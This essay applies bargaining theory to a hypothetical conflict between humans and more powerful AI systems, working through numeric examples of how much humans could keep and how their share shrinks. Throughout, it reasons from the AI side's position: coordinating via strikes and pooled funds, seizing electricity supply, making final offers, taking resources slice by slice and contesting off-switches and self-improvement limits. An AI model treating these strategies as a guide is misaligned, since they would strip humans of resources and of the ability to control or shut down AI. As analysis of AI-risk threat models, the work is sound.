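# The share humans could win by bargaining with more powerful AI, and how it would shrink

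## What a weak party bargains with

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It studies how two sides divide something when both would gain by agreeing but each wants the larger part. Economists use it for wages and house prices, and political scientists use it for wars and treaties. In the 2020s a few philosophers and writers on AI safety began to apply it to a hypothetical future in which AI systems pursue their own goals and have become more powerful than humans. They ask how much land, energy and self-government humans could keep through a deal, and what would happen to the deal as the AI systems grew stronger still.

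The usual explanation for why a stronger side would bargain at all is that fighting destroys things, and the stronger side would bear some of the losses.

### A strip of land

Suppose a shopkeeper's customers have parked for twenty years on a strip of ground beside his shop. A developer buys the plot behind and claims the strip, which is worth $100,000 to either of them. The deeds are unclear, and lawyers on both sides agree that the developer would have an 80% chance of winning in court. A trial would cost each side $15,000, which neither would recover. The developer's lorries also cross the shopkeeper's yard to reach the building site. If relations break down, the shopkeeper will lock the gate, and the delays will cost the developer another $10,000.

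The *stake* is what the two sides are dividing, here the strip, and it counts as 100%. Each side's *fallback* (the "disagreement point" in the technical literature) is what it ends up with if they don't settle. The shopkeeper's fallback is a one-in-five chance of winning the strip, worth $20,000, minus his $15,000 legal bill, or 5% of the stake. The developer's is $80,000 minus $15,000 minus $10,000, or 55%. The two fallbacks add up to only 60% because going to court would use up the other 40%. Both sides therefore do better by settling on any split that gives the shopkeeper more than 5% and less than 45%, and those splits make up the *bargaining range*.

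A side's *cost of conflict* is what it loses from fighting or from the end of cooperation, as a share of the stake. Here it is 15% for the shopkeeper and 25% for the developer. If the strip were worth $1 million, the same legal bill and locked gate would cost the developer only 2.5% of the stake and would hardly influence him.

The shopkeeper's *leverage* is what he can withhold from the developer plus the cost he can impose on him. Here that means the gate and the developer's legal bill, which together come to 25%. If the developer had free lawyers and a second road to the site, the most the shopkeeper could hope for would drop from 45% to 20%, which comes from his one-in-five chance of winning. If the developer were also certain to win, the shopkeeper would have nothing left to bargain with and would have to hope that the developer liked him. For AI systems, the counterpart of that liking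 is *alignment*, the degree to which a system values human welfare for its own sake.

A *settlement* is any stable division that both sides prefer to conflict, whether or not anyone signs it. If the shopkeeper paints parking lines on the third of the strip nearest his door, the developer fences off the rest, and nobody sues, they have reached a settlement even if they never speak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) makes the same point about humans and AI. Bargaining theory applies wherever the two sides can want different things, each can affect how the other fares, and the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. The two sides don't have to negotiate, and a breakdown of cooperation doesn't have to mean war.

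### Worse off by agreement

Before the developer came, the shopkeeper had the use of the whole strip. The best settlement he can get now leaves him with less than half of it, and he would be right to take it. Bargaining protects him only against doing worse than his fallback, which is what he would end up with if they failed to agree now, however well he was doing last year.

Mohseni builds on this gap. The human fallback can be worse than the *pre-AI baseline*, meaning how well off humans were before advanced AI. A deal could then be peaceful, waste nothing and be acceptable to both humans and AI, yet still leave humans worse off than if the AI had never existed. The idea goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who founded modern bargaining theory. In his 1953 treatment, the fallback reflects what each party can do to the other, as well as what each would have alone.

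War is the obvious threat to the human fallback, but the fallback could also shrink peacefully if an AI side outbid humans for land, energy and materials. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid human jobs may survive even when AI is better at everything. But Mohseni reports that Smith allows for an exception, because if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to run more AI could be profitable. If an AI side could get all it wanted without touching anything humans have, the fallback would equal the baseline. Mohseni grants that humans would lose nothing in that case, even with no leverage.

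A smaller share need not mean a poorer life. If the developer's new flats triple the shop's business, a third of the strip may earn the shopkeeper more than the whole of it used to. AI could likewise make the land and power that humans hold far more productive, so that they would need a smaller share to live as well as before. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from some people looking at humans' share and others at the absolute amount they have, which can rise while the share falls.

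### From wars between states to AI

The modern form of this argument comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur even though everyone who fights them suffers losses. He argued that even the winner would have done better to get the same result without fighting, so an explanation of war has to show why the two sides failed to find that deal beforehand. Scholars had often answered that leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, but in his view this doesn't explain why they fail to make a deal.

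Fearon gives the example of two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If the players dislike risk, an even wider range of splits is better for both than fighting. Fearon's result assumes that both sides know there is some true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling, and that the stake can be finely divided. He thought none of these assumptions especially demanding. As examples of dividing a stake, he pointed out that princes used to buy, sell and partition territory, and that Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.

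Fully rational sides can then end up at war in mainly two ways. Each may know something about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff about it. Or both may prefer a deal to fighting, but one side would have an incentive to break it later. The second is called the *commitment problem*. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

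Forum comments helped extend Fearon's argument about states to AI systems. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong 2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, shared a paper in which Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, objected within hours that "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well. In the other, AIs keep them poor and oppressed. He thought the first was acceptable and more or less the default because, citing Fearon's article, war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties who can communicate. This argument does not depend on shared values. Barnett noted that standard economic models assume strangers care nothing for one another, yet do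 not imply that war is the normal state of affairs.

Wei Dai, another frequent writer on AI risk, answered the next day that economists were "still pretty confused about war" and that the two sides might badly misjudge their chances. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%, their claims add up to 149% of the stake. No split then satisfies both unless their expected losses from fighting total at least 49% of the stake. Barnett conceded that human irrationality could cause a war, but argued that this made war plausible, with a chance above 10%, say, rather than the default, since humans are already irrational and most of them live at peace.

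In his more damaging objection, Wei Dai asked how humans would know that an AI side which agreed to a deal would not take everything later, when it was stronger. He expected humans to be dispossessed in the not too distant future, either gradually, through scams, persuasion and theft, or all at once. Humans would by then consume much and produce little, and he observed that societies have often killed or dispossessed such classes, as communist governments did with landlords. This is consistent with Barnett's reading of Fearon, because rational parties may well avoid a war while humans still gradually lose their share, without either side formally breaking the peace.

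*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, develops the dispute into a full paper, published online in *AI & Society* in July 2025. Goldstein said it was partly inspired by a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai, though he may have meant a different exchange from this one. The paper uses the same model as Barnett but reaches a gloomier conclusion. In one example, the weaker side has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting would give it 24% on average and its opponent 56%, so any split that gives the weaker side between 24% and 44% would suit both. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would miss that range, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow fast enough to make today's promises worthless. The two sides also lack the natural stopping points, such as a shared distinction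 between soldiers and civilians, that have kept some human wars limited.

Goldstein compares peace with war, while Mohseni's 2026 formal model compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. That comparison is closer to Wei Dai's second objection and to the question of how much humans would keep.

### A middle band of power

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, enough to carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism. Much weaker systems would pose little risk even with hostile goals. Strategic models would be pointless for much stronger systems. People who step on ant-hills do not bargain with the ants, because the harm that conflict does to the stronger side falls towards nothing as the gap in power grows.

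Above the band, the same arithmetic shows that the most the AI side would concede is zero, unless it cares about humans. It is in the position of a developer who is sure to win, pays no lawyers and has his own road. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, but according to Mohseni they also set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

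Goldstein calls the middle band wide but puts no figures on its edges, and a commenter under his forum post disputed its width. Another commenter thought the bargaining frame was beside the point, since nobody negotiates with a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, and working out how ants might negotiate with humans is a small part of the ants' survival problem. The asteroid comparison goes too far for the systems Goldstein has in mind, which can plan and respond to threats. The doubt about width is harder to dismiss, because if AI passes from weaker than humans to far stronger within a few years, humans will have something to bargain with for only those few years.

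### What the argument takes for granted

The argument requires an AI side with goals of its own. Goldstein expects one because companies want systems that can pursue goals independently, and because training instils goals only indirectly, so a system may end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems reliably behave as if they pursued goals, and that these can differ from human ones, without making any claim about what goes on inside the systems. If AI stays a tool, the people who control it become the strong party and everyone else the weak one, and the same reasoning about fallbacks applies.

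The two sides must also want the same resources. The usual reason to expect this is that more power and resources help with almost any goal, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Goldstein himself allows that AIs may care little about physical territory and fight instead over information and control of the internet, and Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. But computing needs electricity and chips made from mined materials, so even AIs with no interest in land for its own sake would compete for some of what people use.

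Finally, the AI side has to be able to act as a party. Barnett doubted this in 2024, noting that it is easy to pick out a subset of humanity that holds more than 99% of the world's wealth, yet such subsets do not seize the rest, largely because they are not coordinated groups. Goldstein sketches how AIs might coordinate, first through strikes at the companies that employ them, pooled funds and online voting, then through mutual protection and something like taxes. He adds that they could fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as one. The assumption that AIs can act as a party is probably the shakiest one a settlement depends on. A loose crowd of AIs could do plenty of damage, but it is harder to see who would hold its members to an agreed division.

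No AI system has yet made a settlement of this kind with humans, or had the power to demand one, so nobody can test the argument directly. Mathematical models can show what follows from the argument's assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Measurements of how much land and energy people need, and of how far AI still depends on human work, help estimate how much leverage humans have today. In laboratory games, researchers can watch people and AI systems bargain from unequal positions, usually over small sums. The longest record comes from treaties and borders after power shifted between peoples and states, where the stakes were very large but both sides were human.

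## Theory: how large a share a weak party can win

The limits of 5% and 45% in the shopkeeper's dispute come from a general formula that Fearon worked out for wars between states. He represented the stake as a line from 0 to 1 and treated war as a lottery in which the winner takes the whole line and both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins.

Let *p* be the percentage chance that humans would win a conflict with the AI side, and let *a* and *h* be the costs of conflict to the AI side and to humans, as percentages of the stake. The human fallback is *p* − *h*, and humans prefer any settlement that gives them more. The AI side's fallback is 100 − *p* − *a*, so it prefers any settlement that gives humans less than *p* + *a*. The bargaining range therefore runs from *p* − *h* to *p* + *a*. Its width, *a* + *h*, is the total cost of the conflict.

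Suppose humans have a 5% chance of winning a fight that would cost them 4% of the stake and the AI side 8%. Nobody knows the real figures, and these are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Fighting would be worth 1% of the stake to humans (5% minus 4%) and 87% to the AI side (95% minus 8%), so any deal that gives humans between 1% and 13% suits both. The AI side would give up as much as 13%, more than twice the 5% that humans could expect to win before costs, because fighting would cost it 8%.

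A mediator who knew each side's chance of winning could propose one split in the range without knowing what either would lose by fighting. That split gives humans 5%, their chance of winning, and spares both sides the losses of a war. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the mathematical literature, note that a split in proportion to the chances of winning is always better than war for both sides, as long as neither likes gambling.

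### Who makes the last offer

If the AI side can make one final offer, it will offer humans 1% or slightly more, since they would do no better by refusing. If humans can make the final offer, they will ask for 13%, which is thirteen times as much, even though the odds and costs are the same.

A side can make a final offer by acting, without any talking. In Fearon's version, one state changes the situation, for example by occupying territory, and the other must accept the change or fight. With full information, the first state takes as much as the second will accept without fighting. An AI side would be making this kind of offer if it took control of 99% of the electricity supply and left humans to decide whether to resist.

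Both sides would like to be the one that cannot back down, which is dangerous. If humans bind themselves to demanding 13% and the AI side binds itself to demanding 99%, the claims add up to 112% and they fight a war neither wanted. Baliga and Sjöström model a case in which each side can try to bind itself and succeeds with some fixed probability. When trying has little downside, both try, and both demand the most that an unbound opponent would accept. If each attempt has an even chance of success, both succeed one time in four and war follows, even though neither side has any secrets.

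AI systems may be better than states at binding themselves. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two AIs that can each make a conditional commitment to a bargaining procedure in advance. An AI could, for example, commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. DiGiovanni does not assume that the two AIs will settle on compatible demands. His model has no human party, but a human government that cannot credibly bind its successors would be at a serious disadvantage against such an AI and would tend to receive take-it-or-leave-it offers.

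### When humans cannot win

If the human chance of winning falls from 5% to zero and the costs stay the same, the top of the range drops from 13% to 8%. The bottom becomes minus 4%, so humans would rather hold nothing than fight, because in a war they would also lose things outside the stake, such as their lives. Since a share cannot be negative, the range runs from 0% to 8%.

That 8% is exactly the AI side's cost of conflict. A side with no chance of winning can get at most what the stronger side would lose by removing it. If the AI side would lose 1% of the stake by removing humans, humans could get at most 1%. If it would lose nothing, they would get nothing, even if they made the final offer and bargained skillfully. Under these assumptions, a weak party's share depends on the damage it can do, including the loss of whatever it supplies. The formal model and measurements discussed later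 address how much an AI side would lose if human work stopped.

A fixed cost, like the developer's legal bill, is a smaller share of a larger stake. If the stake grows from 100 units to 1,000 and removing humans still costs the AI side 8 units, the ceiling on the human share falls from 8% to 0.8%, though humans can still get up to 8 units. They would be no poorer than before but would have no claim on the new wealth. In this model, economic growth helps humans only if it also makes them costlier to remove.

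If humans would rather end up with nothing than fight, the AI side can offer them nothing and expect them to accept. To get close to the 8% ceiling, humans need both the means to do damage and a way to convince the AI side that they would fight anyway.

### Splitting the gains

Between the two extremes, economists most often use a rule from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The rule is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without cooperation. In the example, a human share of 4% gives humans a gain of 3 points and the AI side a gain of 9, for a product of 27. A share of 10% also gives 27. A share of 7% gives each side 6 points, for a product of 36, the largest possible. When both sides value each extra unit equally, Nash's rule splits the gains in half.

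Nash justified the product by listing conditions that any reasonable answer should meet and showing that only the product meets them, rather than by arguing that it looked fair. Two rational people won't settle on a division if another would be better for both. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally, which he described as assuming equal bargaining skill. And if they would choose a certain division, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

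The last condition is the contentious one, and it matters when humans cannot win. Nash's rule would then split the 12 points of gain into 6 and 6, lifting humans from minus 4% to 2%. The AI side can't hold more than the whole stake, so the most it can gain is 8 points, from 92% to 100%, while humans could in principle gain 12. This limit doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because it only removes options that the two sides would not have chosen. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions and reaches a solution in which each side gains in proportion to the most it could have gained. That gives humans 3.2%. With the original figures, both rules give humans 7%. The difference at the bottom of the range is about 1% of everything, which is large for a party getting 2% or 3%.

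Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, explains the equal split by arguing that the side with the bigger share has more to lose if talks break down, so it has less incentive to be tough. This holds when the sides differ only in what they stand to gain. To allow for other differences, economists give each side a weight for its bargaining power, meaning any advantage that doesn't come from the fallbacks. The human share becomes *p* − *h* plus a fraction of the 12 points equal to the humans' weight. If that weight is one half, humans get 7%, and if it is one tenth, they get 2.2%.

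### Why having more to lose makes a side poorer

If the two sides split the gains from avoiding conflict equally, the human share is *p* + (*a* − *h*)/2. It rises by half a point for each extra point of cost to the AI side and falls by the same amount for each extra point of cost to humans. Suppose a conflict would cost humans 12% instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged. The AI side is still willing to give up as much as 13% to avoid fighting, but humans now have more to lose from a fight, so their share under Nash's rule falls from 7% to 3%.

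| Human chance of winning | AI side's cost | Human cost | Bargaining range | Human share if gains split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 1% to 13% | 7% |
| 5% | 8% | 12% | 0% to 13% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% to 6% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% to 8% | 2% |
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% to 1% | 0% |

In the last row, humans have something to bargain with, since the AI side would lose 1% by removing them. Nash's rule still gives humans nothing, because avoiding a 4% loss is already a bigger gain for them than the AI side gets.

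Either side may therefore want to make the conflict worse. Nash's 1950 paper ruled this out by considering only cases in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats, where each side chooses what it will do if talks fail. If the AI side threatened a harsher war that would raise human losses from fighting from 4% to 12% and its own from 8% to 10%, the human share would drop from 7% to 4%. The threat would be worth making, even though the AI side would lose more if the war came.

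Humans can do the same, but only with threats that hurt the AI side more than they hurt humans. A plan that added 6 points to the AI side's cost and 10 to the human cost would raise the top of the range from 13% to 19% but lower the human share to 5%. Stores of food and medicine might help more. If they cut the human cost from 4% to 1%, the share would rise to 8.5% without any new threat.

Nash's theory requires both sides to be bound by their threats. Critics have long found this awkward, because it is unclear why anyone would carry out a threat that hurts them too. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave his solution a firmer basis, then extended the reasoning to parties that deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, for whom enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Humans and an AI side would presumably deal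 with each other for a long time, but it is much less certain that they could sign contracts that anyone would enforce.

### Patience

Nash's conditions describe the result of bargaining but not the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both sides lose by delaying, because each values a gain less the later it comes. A patience figure of 0.9 means a gain one round from now is worth 90% of the same gain today.

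Each proposer offers the other side just enough that it would gain nothing by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. Rubinstein showed that this leads to a single outcome, agreed without delay. If the first proposer's patience is *d*₁ and the other side's is *d*₂, the first proposer gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂) of what they are dividing. Suppose humans and the AI side bargain this way over the 12 points that a conflict would destroy, and humans make the first proposal. If both have a patience of 0.9, humans win 53% of the 12 points and end up with 7.3% of the stake. If the AI side's patience rises to 0.99, humans win only 9% of the points and end up with 2.1% of the stake.

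The result is harsher still if each side loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. The side that loses less per round takes everything if it makes the first offer. If the other side makes the first offer, that side keeps only as much as its opponent loses per round. If humans lose 2 points per round and the AI side loses 1, humans who make the first offer get 1 of the 12 points, for a total of 2% of the stake.

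In Rubinstein's formula, a side's share grows with its patience, but the formula doesn't determine which side is more patient. AIs could be, since they don't age or face elections. Yet an AI side that could not expand until it had a settlement might lose more from a month's delay than humans would, and then humans would benefit from stalling.

Rubinstein's single answer also depends on the rules. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The advantage then passes from the first proposer to the second. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) assume that what each side receives during a disagreement depends on both sides' actions. If the players are patient enough, the model can have many solutions, including wasteful ones in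 which fully informed, rational parties delay an agreement. Humans and AIs could help or hurt each other while they bargained, so Busch and Wen's model seems closer to their case than Rubinstein's.

### Changing the assumptions

The worked example treats the AI side as indifferent to risk. If it instead dislikes gambling, humans could get more. For example, the value it places on a share might rise with the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much to it as the whole. Ignoring the costs of fighting, an AI side with a 95% chance of winning everything would then settle for about 90% with certainty, and humans could get almost 10% instead of 5%. Including those costs would increase the share humans could get.

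This extra margin shrinks as the human chance of winning falls, and it disappears when the AI side is sure to win, because that side then runs no risk of losing. Uncertainty about how much a fight would destroy would still help humans. If removing them had a one-in-ten chance of destroying 80% of the stake and otherwise destroyed nothing, the average loss would be 8%, but the same cautious AI side would give up nearly 11% to avoid the risk. Humans who dislike risk get less when the AI side makes the final offer, because they will accept less than they could expect on average from fighting.

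Fearon thought that few leaders had ever liked gambling with their state's survival, with Hitler a possible exception. There is no comparable record for AI systems. An AI whose goal required nearly all of the available resources might prefer a 95% chance of getting everything to a certain 95%, because it would value having almost everything far more than having most of it. If it valued a share in proportion to its square, it would need a guaranteed 97.5% to give up that gamble, before counting the costs of conflict.

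The human share also depends on what the fighting destroys. In the main example, each side bears its own separate losses. If war instead destroys a fifth of the stake, whoever wins, and does no other damage, most of the loss falls on the AI side, because it expected to win. The range for the human share becomes 4% to 24%, and equal gains give humans 14%. If humans have no chance of winning, they can still get up to 20%, and Nash's rule gives them 10%. A weak party thus does better when the damage it threatens falls on the prize itself, such as power stations and chip factories. It does worse if the damage would also harm it directly. For example, if humans would also lose lives and livelihoods worth another 10% of the stake, their share under Nash's rule falls from 10% to 5%.

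A disagreement about the odds can remove the bargaining range, as in Wei Dai's objection to Barnett. In the main example, the two sides' estimates of the humans' chance of winning can differ by up to 12 points before this happens. With the AI side's estimate at 5%, the two sides can still settle if the humans' estimate is 15%, but not if it is 20%. If the AI side's cost of war fell to 1%, the limit would be 5 points, and the disagreement between 15% and 5% would lead to war.

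Fearon's example of such a gap is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence knew much more about Russian weaknesses in the region. Telling the Russians this might have produced a better offer, but it would have spoiled the plan of attack.

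War can occur even when both sides agree on the odds of winning, if one side doesn't know what fighting would cost the other. Suppose the AI side makes the final offer and does not know whether fighting would cost humans 4% or only 1%. Humans will accept 1% if their cost is 4%, but will hold out for 4% if their cost is 1%. Offering 4% avoids war and leaves the AI side with 96%. Offering 1% leaves it with 99% if humans accept and 87% if they fight. The low offer is better for the AI side whenever the chance that humans would fight is below one in four, so it would accept, say, a 20% risk of war. If fighting cost the AI side only 2%, it would make the low offer even if the risk of war were close to 50%.

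Fearon showed that plain announcements change nothing in this sort of game, because humans of either kind would tell the AI side that they are the tougher kind. Only costly steps, such as building weapons or mobilising, carry information, and some of these raise the risk of war. When only the costs of war are secret, the mediator's split in proportion to the odds of winning still satisfies everyone. But when military strength itself is secret, Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, since a strong side wants more than a weak one and a weak side will pretend to be strong.

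### How far the arithmetic reaches

Political scientists now largely take this view of war for granted. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks it has displaced the older idea of war as a means to victory. They add that, on this view, power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war. They see the theory's major challenge as doubts about whether leaders are rational. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when the other side bargains hard, but Fearon himself admitted that he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so.

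The theory is better at setting limits than at predicting events. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The human share is similarly hard to predict. Under the formula, an AI side indifferent to human welfare would not knowingly give up more than *p* + *a*, but where the share falls below that limit depends on the bargaining procedure and on each side's patience and willingness to risk conflict.

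People don't always play by these rules either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness and learning mattered as well as rationality, and that players were biased toward refusing unequal offers. This bias could help humans, because a side known to reject unequal offers is harder to exploit, but it could also start a war over a share they should have accepted.

The inputs are the greater weakness. If the AI side's cost is 2% instead of 8%, the ceiling in the main example falls from 13% to 7%, and theory can't determine which cost is right. It does provide a test for optimistic forecasts. Someone who expects humans with no chance of winning to keep a fifth of the stake has to believe that removing them would cost the AI side at least that much, that the AI side cares about human welfare or strongly dislikes risk, or that one of the model's other assumptions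 is wrong. The calculated share also holds only while *p*, *a* and *h* stay the same, which might not be long if AI is improving fast.

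## Theory: why the share shrinks and early terms are reopened

In the main example, the AI side would lose 8% of the stake by fighting. Suppose 5 of those points come from losing human work and 3 from sabotage of power stations and networks. Humans also have a 5% chance of winning, so the AI side would concede up to 13% of the stake. The loss of human work, the damage from sabotage and the humans' chance of winning can all shrink over time, for different reasons.

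### What wears leverage away

The AI side's *independence* is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. An AI side with 95% independence would lose 5% of its output if people stopped working for it. If robots then took over most mining and chip-making, independence might rise to 99%, and the most humans could get would drop from 13% to 9%, even though they would be working as hard as before and would be no worse at fighting. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can maintain the whole supply chain for computing. But he assumes that independence will rise rather than proving it, and he grants that new tasks for people may keep appearing.

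The AI side can also make itself harder to hurt by spreading its computers over more sites, keeping spare copies of its software and guarding its power lines. If the damage humans could do fell from 3% to 1%, the ceiling would drop by another 2 points, to 7%, even if humans kept every weapon they had.

Economic growth dilutes some kinds of leverage more than others. A threat to do a fixed amount of damage matters less as the stake grows, but a given chance of winning the whole stake grows in value with it. A 5% chance of taking everything is worth 5 units when the stake is 100 and 50 when it is 1,000. The value of human work grows as fast as the economy if the economy still needs people in the same proportion, and more slowly if the growth comes from machines that run without them.

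The threat of damage also supports a smaller yearly share the longer a settlement lasts, because a war happens once while a settlement requires the AI side to give up something every year. Suppose the AI side is sure to win, has no use for human work and would lose 8% of one year's stake in the fighting. It would give up at most that much in total to avoid the war, or 0.8% a year over ten years. Losing human work would hurt the AI side every year, so as long as it needs people, their work supports a lasting share better than the threat of sabotage does.

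Finally, human concessions can make the AI side stronger. If it gains another tenth of the electricity supply, it can run more computers and design better machines, and so ask for the next tenth with better odds of winning a fight.

### Giving way slice by slice

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a draft paper on states dividing territory, showed that a side in this position should usually accept the first demand, even though conceding may lead to further demands. In each round of his model, one state announces a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war, which eliminates one of them for good. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so whatever it gives up now weakens it in the next round. Both states know all this.

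Suppose the AI side takes the role of the state that announces the divisions, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the stake. Humans who hold half of the stake then have an even chance. Suppose also that a war would cost humans 4% of the value of the stake over the whole future, and that their patience is 0.9, so a cost put off for one round weighs 10% less. By giving way now, humans put off the war for a round and save a tenth of 4%, or 0.4%. The AI side can therefore take 0.4% of the stake, and humans do no better by fighting over it. They face the same choice in the next round, from a slightly worse position, and give way again. After 100 rounds, their share has fallen from 50% to 10%. Once it reaches 4%, their expected gain from fighting only equals the cost, so the AI side can take the rest at once.

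In general, each slice is *h* × (1 − *d*), where *h* is the human cost of conflict and *d* is human patience. Fearon writes it as *c*(1 − *d*)² because he measures the cost in rounds of holding the whole stake. If patience rose to 0.99, each slice would shrink to 0.04%, and the decline would take ten times as many rounds.

The humans in this model foresee the entire decline. At the start, their shrinking share is worth 46% of everything to them, exactly what they would get by fighting at once. The worst losses come so late that they have little effect on this value.

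If territory had no effect on the odds, the AI side would take 4% in the first round and then stop. When concessions weaken the side making them, that side gives up less at a time. Here the AI side needs ten rounds to gain the same 4%, but it keeps gaining after that.

The slicing stops if the shrinking side loses power more slowly than it loses resources. Suppose each 1% of the stake changes the odds of winning a fight by only half a point, so that humans who hold 10% still have a 30% chance. They would rather fight than live with 10%, so the AI side has to hand some back. With the same costs and patience, the division settles with humans holding 42%, almost wherever it began. If each 1% changes the odds by one and a half points, an even split does not last. Humans lose less than 0.3% in the first round, but each slice is larger than the one before, until they have nothing. Scholars of international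 relations call the first case defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

Fearon proved that both patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure, as long as either side can choose to fight in each round. In the in-between case, where each side's chance of winning a fight matches its share, the outcome depends entirely on who announces the divisions. If humans announced them, the AI side would be the one to lose a slice of its share each time.

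Nobody knows which pattern would fit humans and AI. Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons favour defence among the major powers, and a human side with a secure arsenal might keep a fair chance of holding a small part of the world's resources. But computing power can help to build better AI, so each new data centre might add more to the AI side's strength than the last, which would speed up the decline.

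Real states have sometimes fought when they were almost certain to lose. Fearon's examples of small states fighting great powers include Finland against the Soviet Union and Poland against Germany, both in 1939. He suggests that these states wanted to build a reputation, hoped for outside help or had leaders whose incentives differed from their citizens'. Humans might resist AI for similar reasons, though outside help is hard to imagine.

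### When a concession is worth a war

In Fearon's model, the weaker side gives way only if its odds fall smoothly with each concession. Suppose humans hold 40% of the stake behind a river and have a 30% chance of winning a war. Their losses from fighting would equal 4% of the stake, and the AI side's would equal 8%. Fighting is worth 62% to the AI side (70% minus 8%), and it holds only 60%, so it will attack unless it gets another 2%. Humans would rather hand over 2% and keep 38%, since fighting is worth only 26% to them (30% minus 4%). But that 2% includes the river bank, and without it humans' chance of winning drops to 10%. The AI side could then leave them with only 6% (10% minus 4%). So humans fight, although both sides would prefer a border that stayed at 38%.

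A side can also get much more in the end if it can take very small amounts at a time. If the AI side could take resources only in blocks of 1%, humans with half the stake and even odds of winning would fight rather than lose a block, because putting off the war would save them only 0.4%. The AI side would lose more by fighting than it could hope to win, so it would not try to take one.

Sonin (2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, found a similar result for payments that a weaker party makes to keep an aggressor from attacking. When neither side can commit to future actions, a continuous stream of payments works better than a lump sum, because the aggressor has a reason to hold back only while it expects more payments. If each extra unit is worth the same to a side however much it already has, the peace can last even though the payments themselves shift the balance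 of power.

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would argue over concessions that would themselves shift power. For example, AIs might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want a switch that turns AIs off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited self-improvement would shift some power. In Fearon's model, though, limited shifts make a peaceful deal possible, although the side that concedes gradually loses power. Humans could, for instance, allow AIs a little more computing power each year. The off-switch is more like the river bank, because it either works or it doesn't, and whichever side gave way would lose a great deal of power at once.

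### Two periods, two outcomes

Power can also shift without anyone conceding anything, for instance because one side's technology improves faster. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that the same mechanism explains both wars of this kind and the river-bank kind. A side that is strong now but declining needs compensation for not fighting while it can still win. Much of that compensation would have to come later, when the rising side no longer has any reason to provide it. If the declining side would lose more from the shift in power than the two sides would save by avoiding war, no believable offer is enough.

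Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps the stake in both. Fighting has a one-time cost of 0.04 for humans and 0.08 for the AI side.

Suppose humans have a 5% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 1% chance in the second. Fighting now is worth 0.06 to them, which is 5% of the 2 at stake over both periods, minus the 0.04 they lose by fighting. The AI side can avoid war by giving humans 0.06 in the first period and nothing afterwards. It then keeps 1.94, compared with 1.82 from a war. In the second period, humans cannot credibly threaten to fight, because they would expect to lose more than they gained. Even if they could make the final offer, they would get no more than 0.09.

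Now suppose the human chance of winning falls from 70% to 5%. Fighting in the first period is worth 1.36 to humans. For that period, the AI side could offer them at most the entire stake, worth 1. In the second period, it could secure 0.87 by fighting, so it would leave humans at most 0.13, or only 0.01 if it made the final offer. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.13 or 1.01 to humans, depending on who makes the final offer, so they fight.

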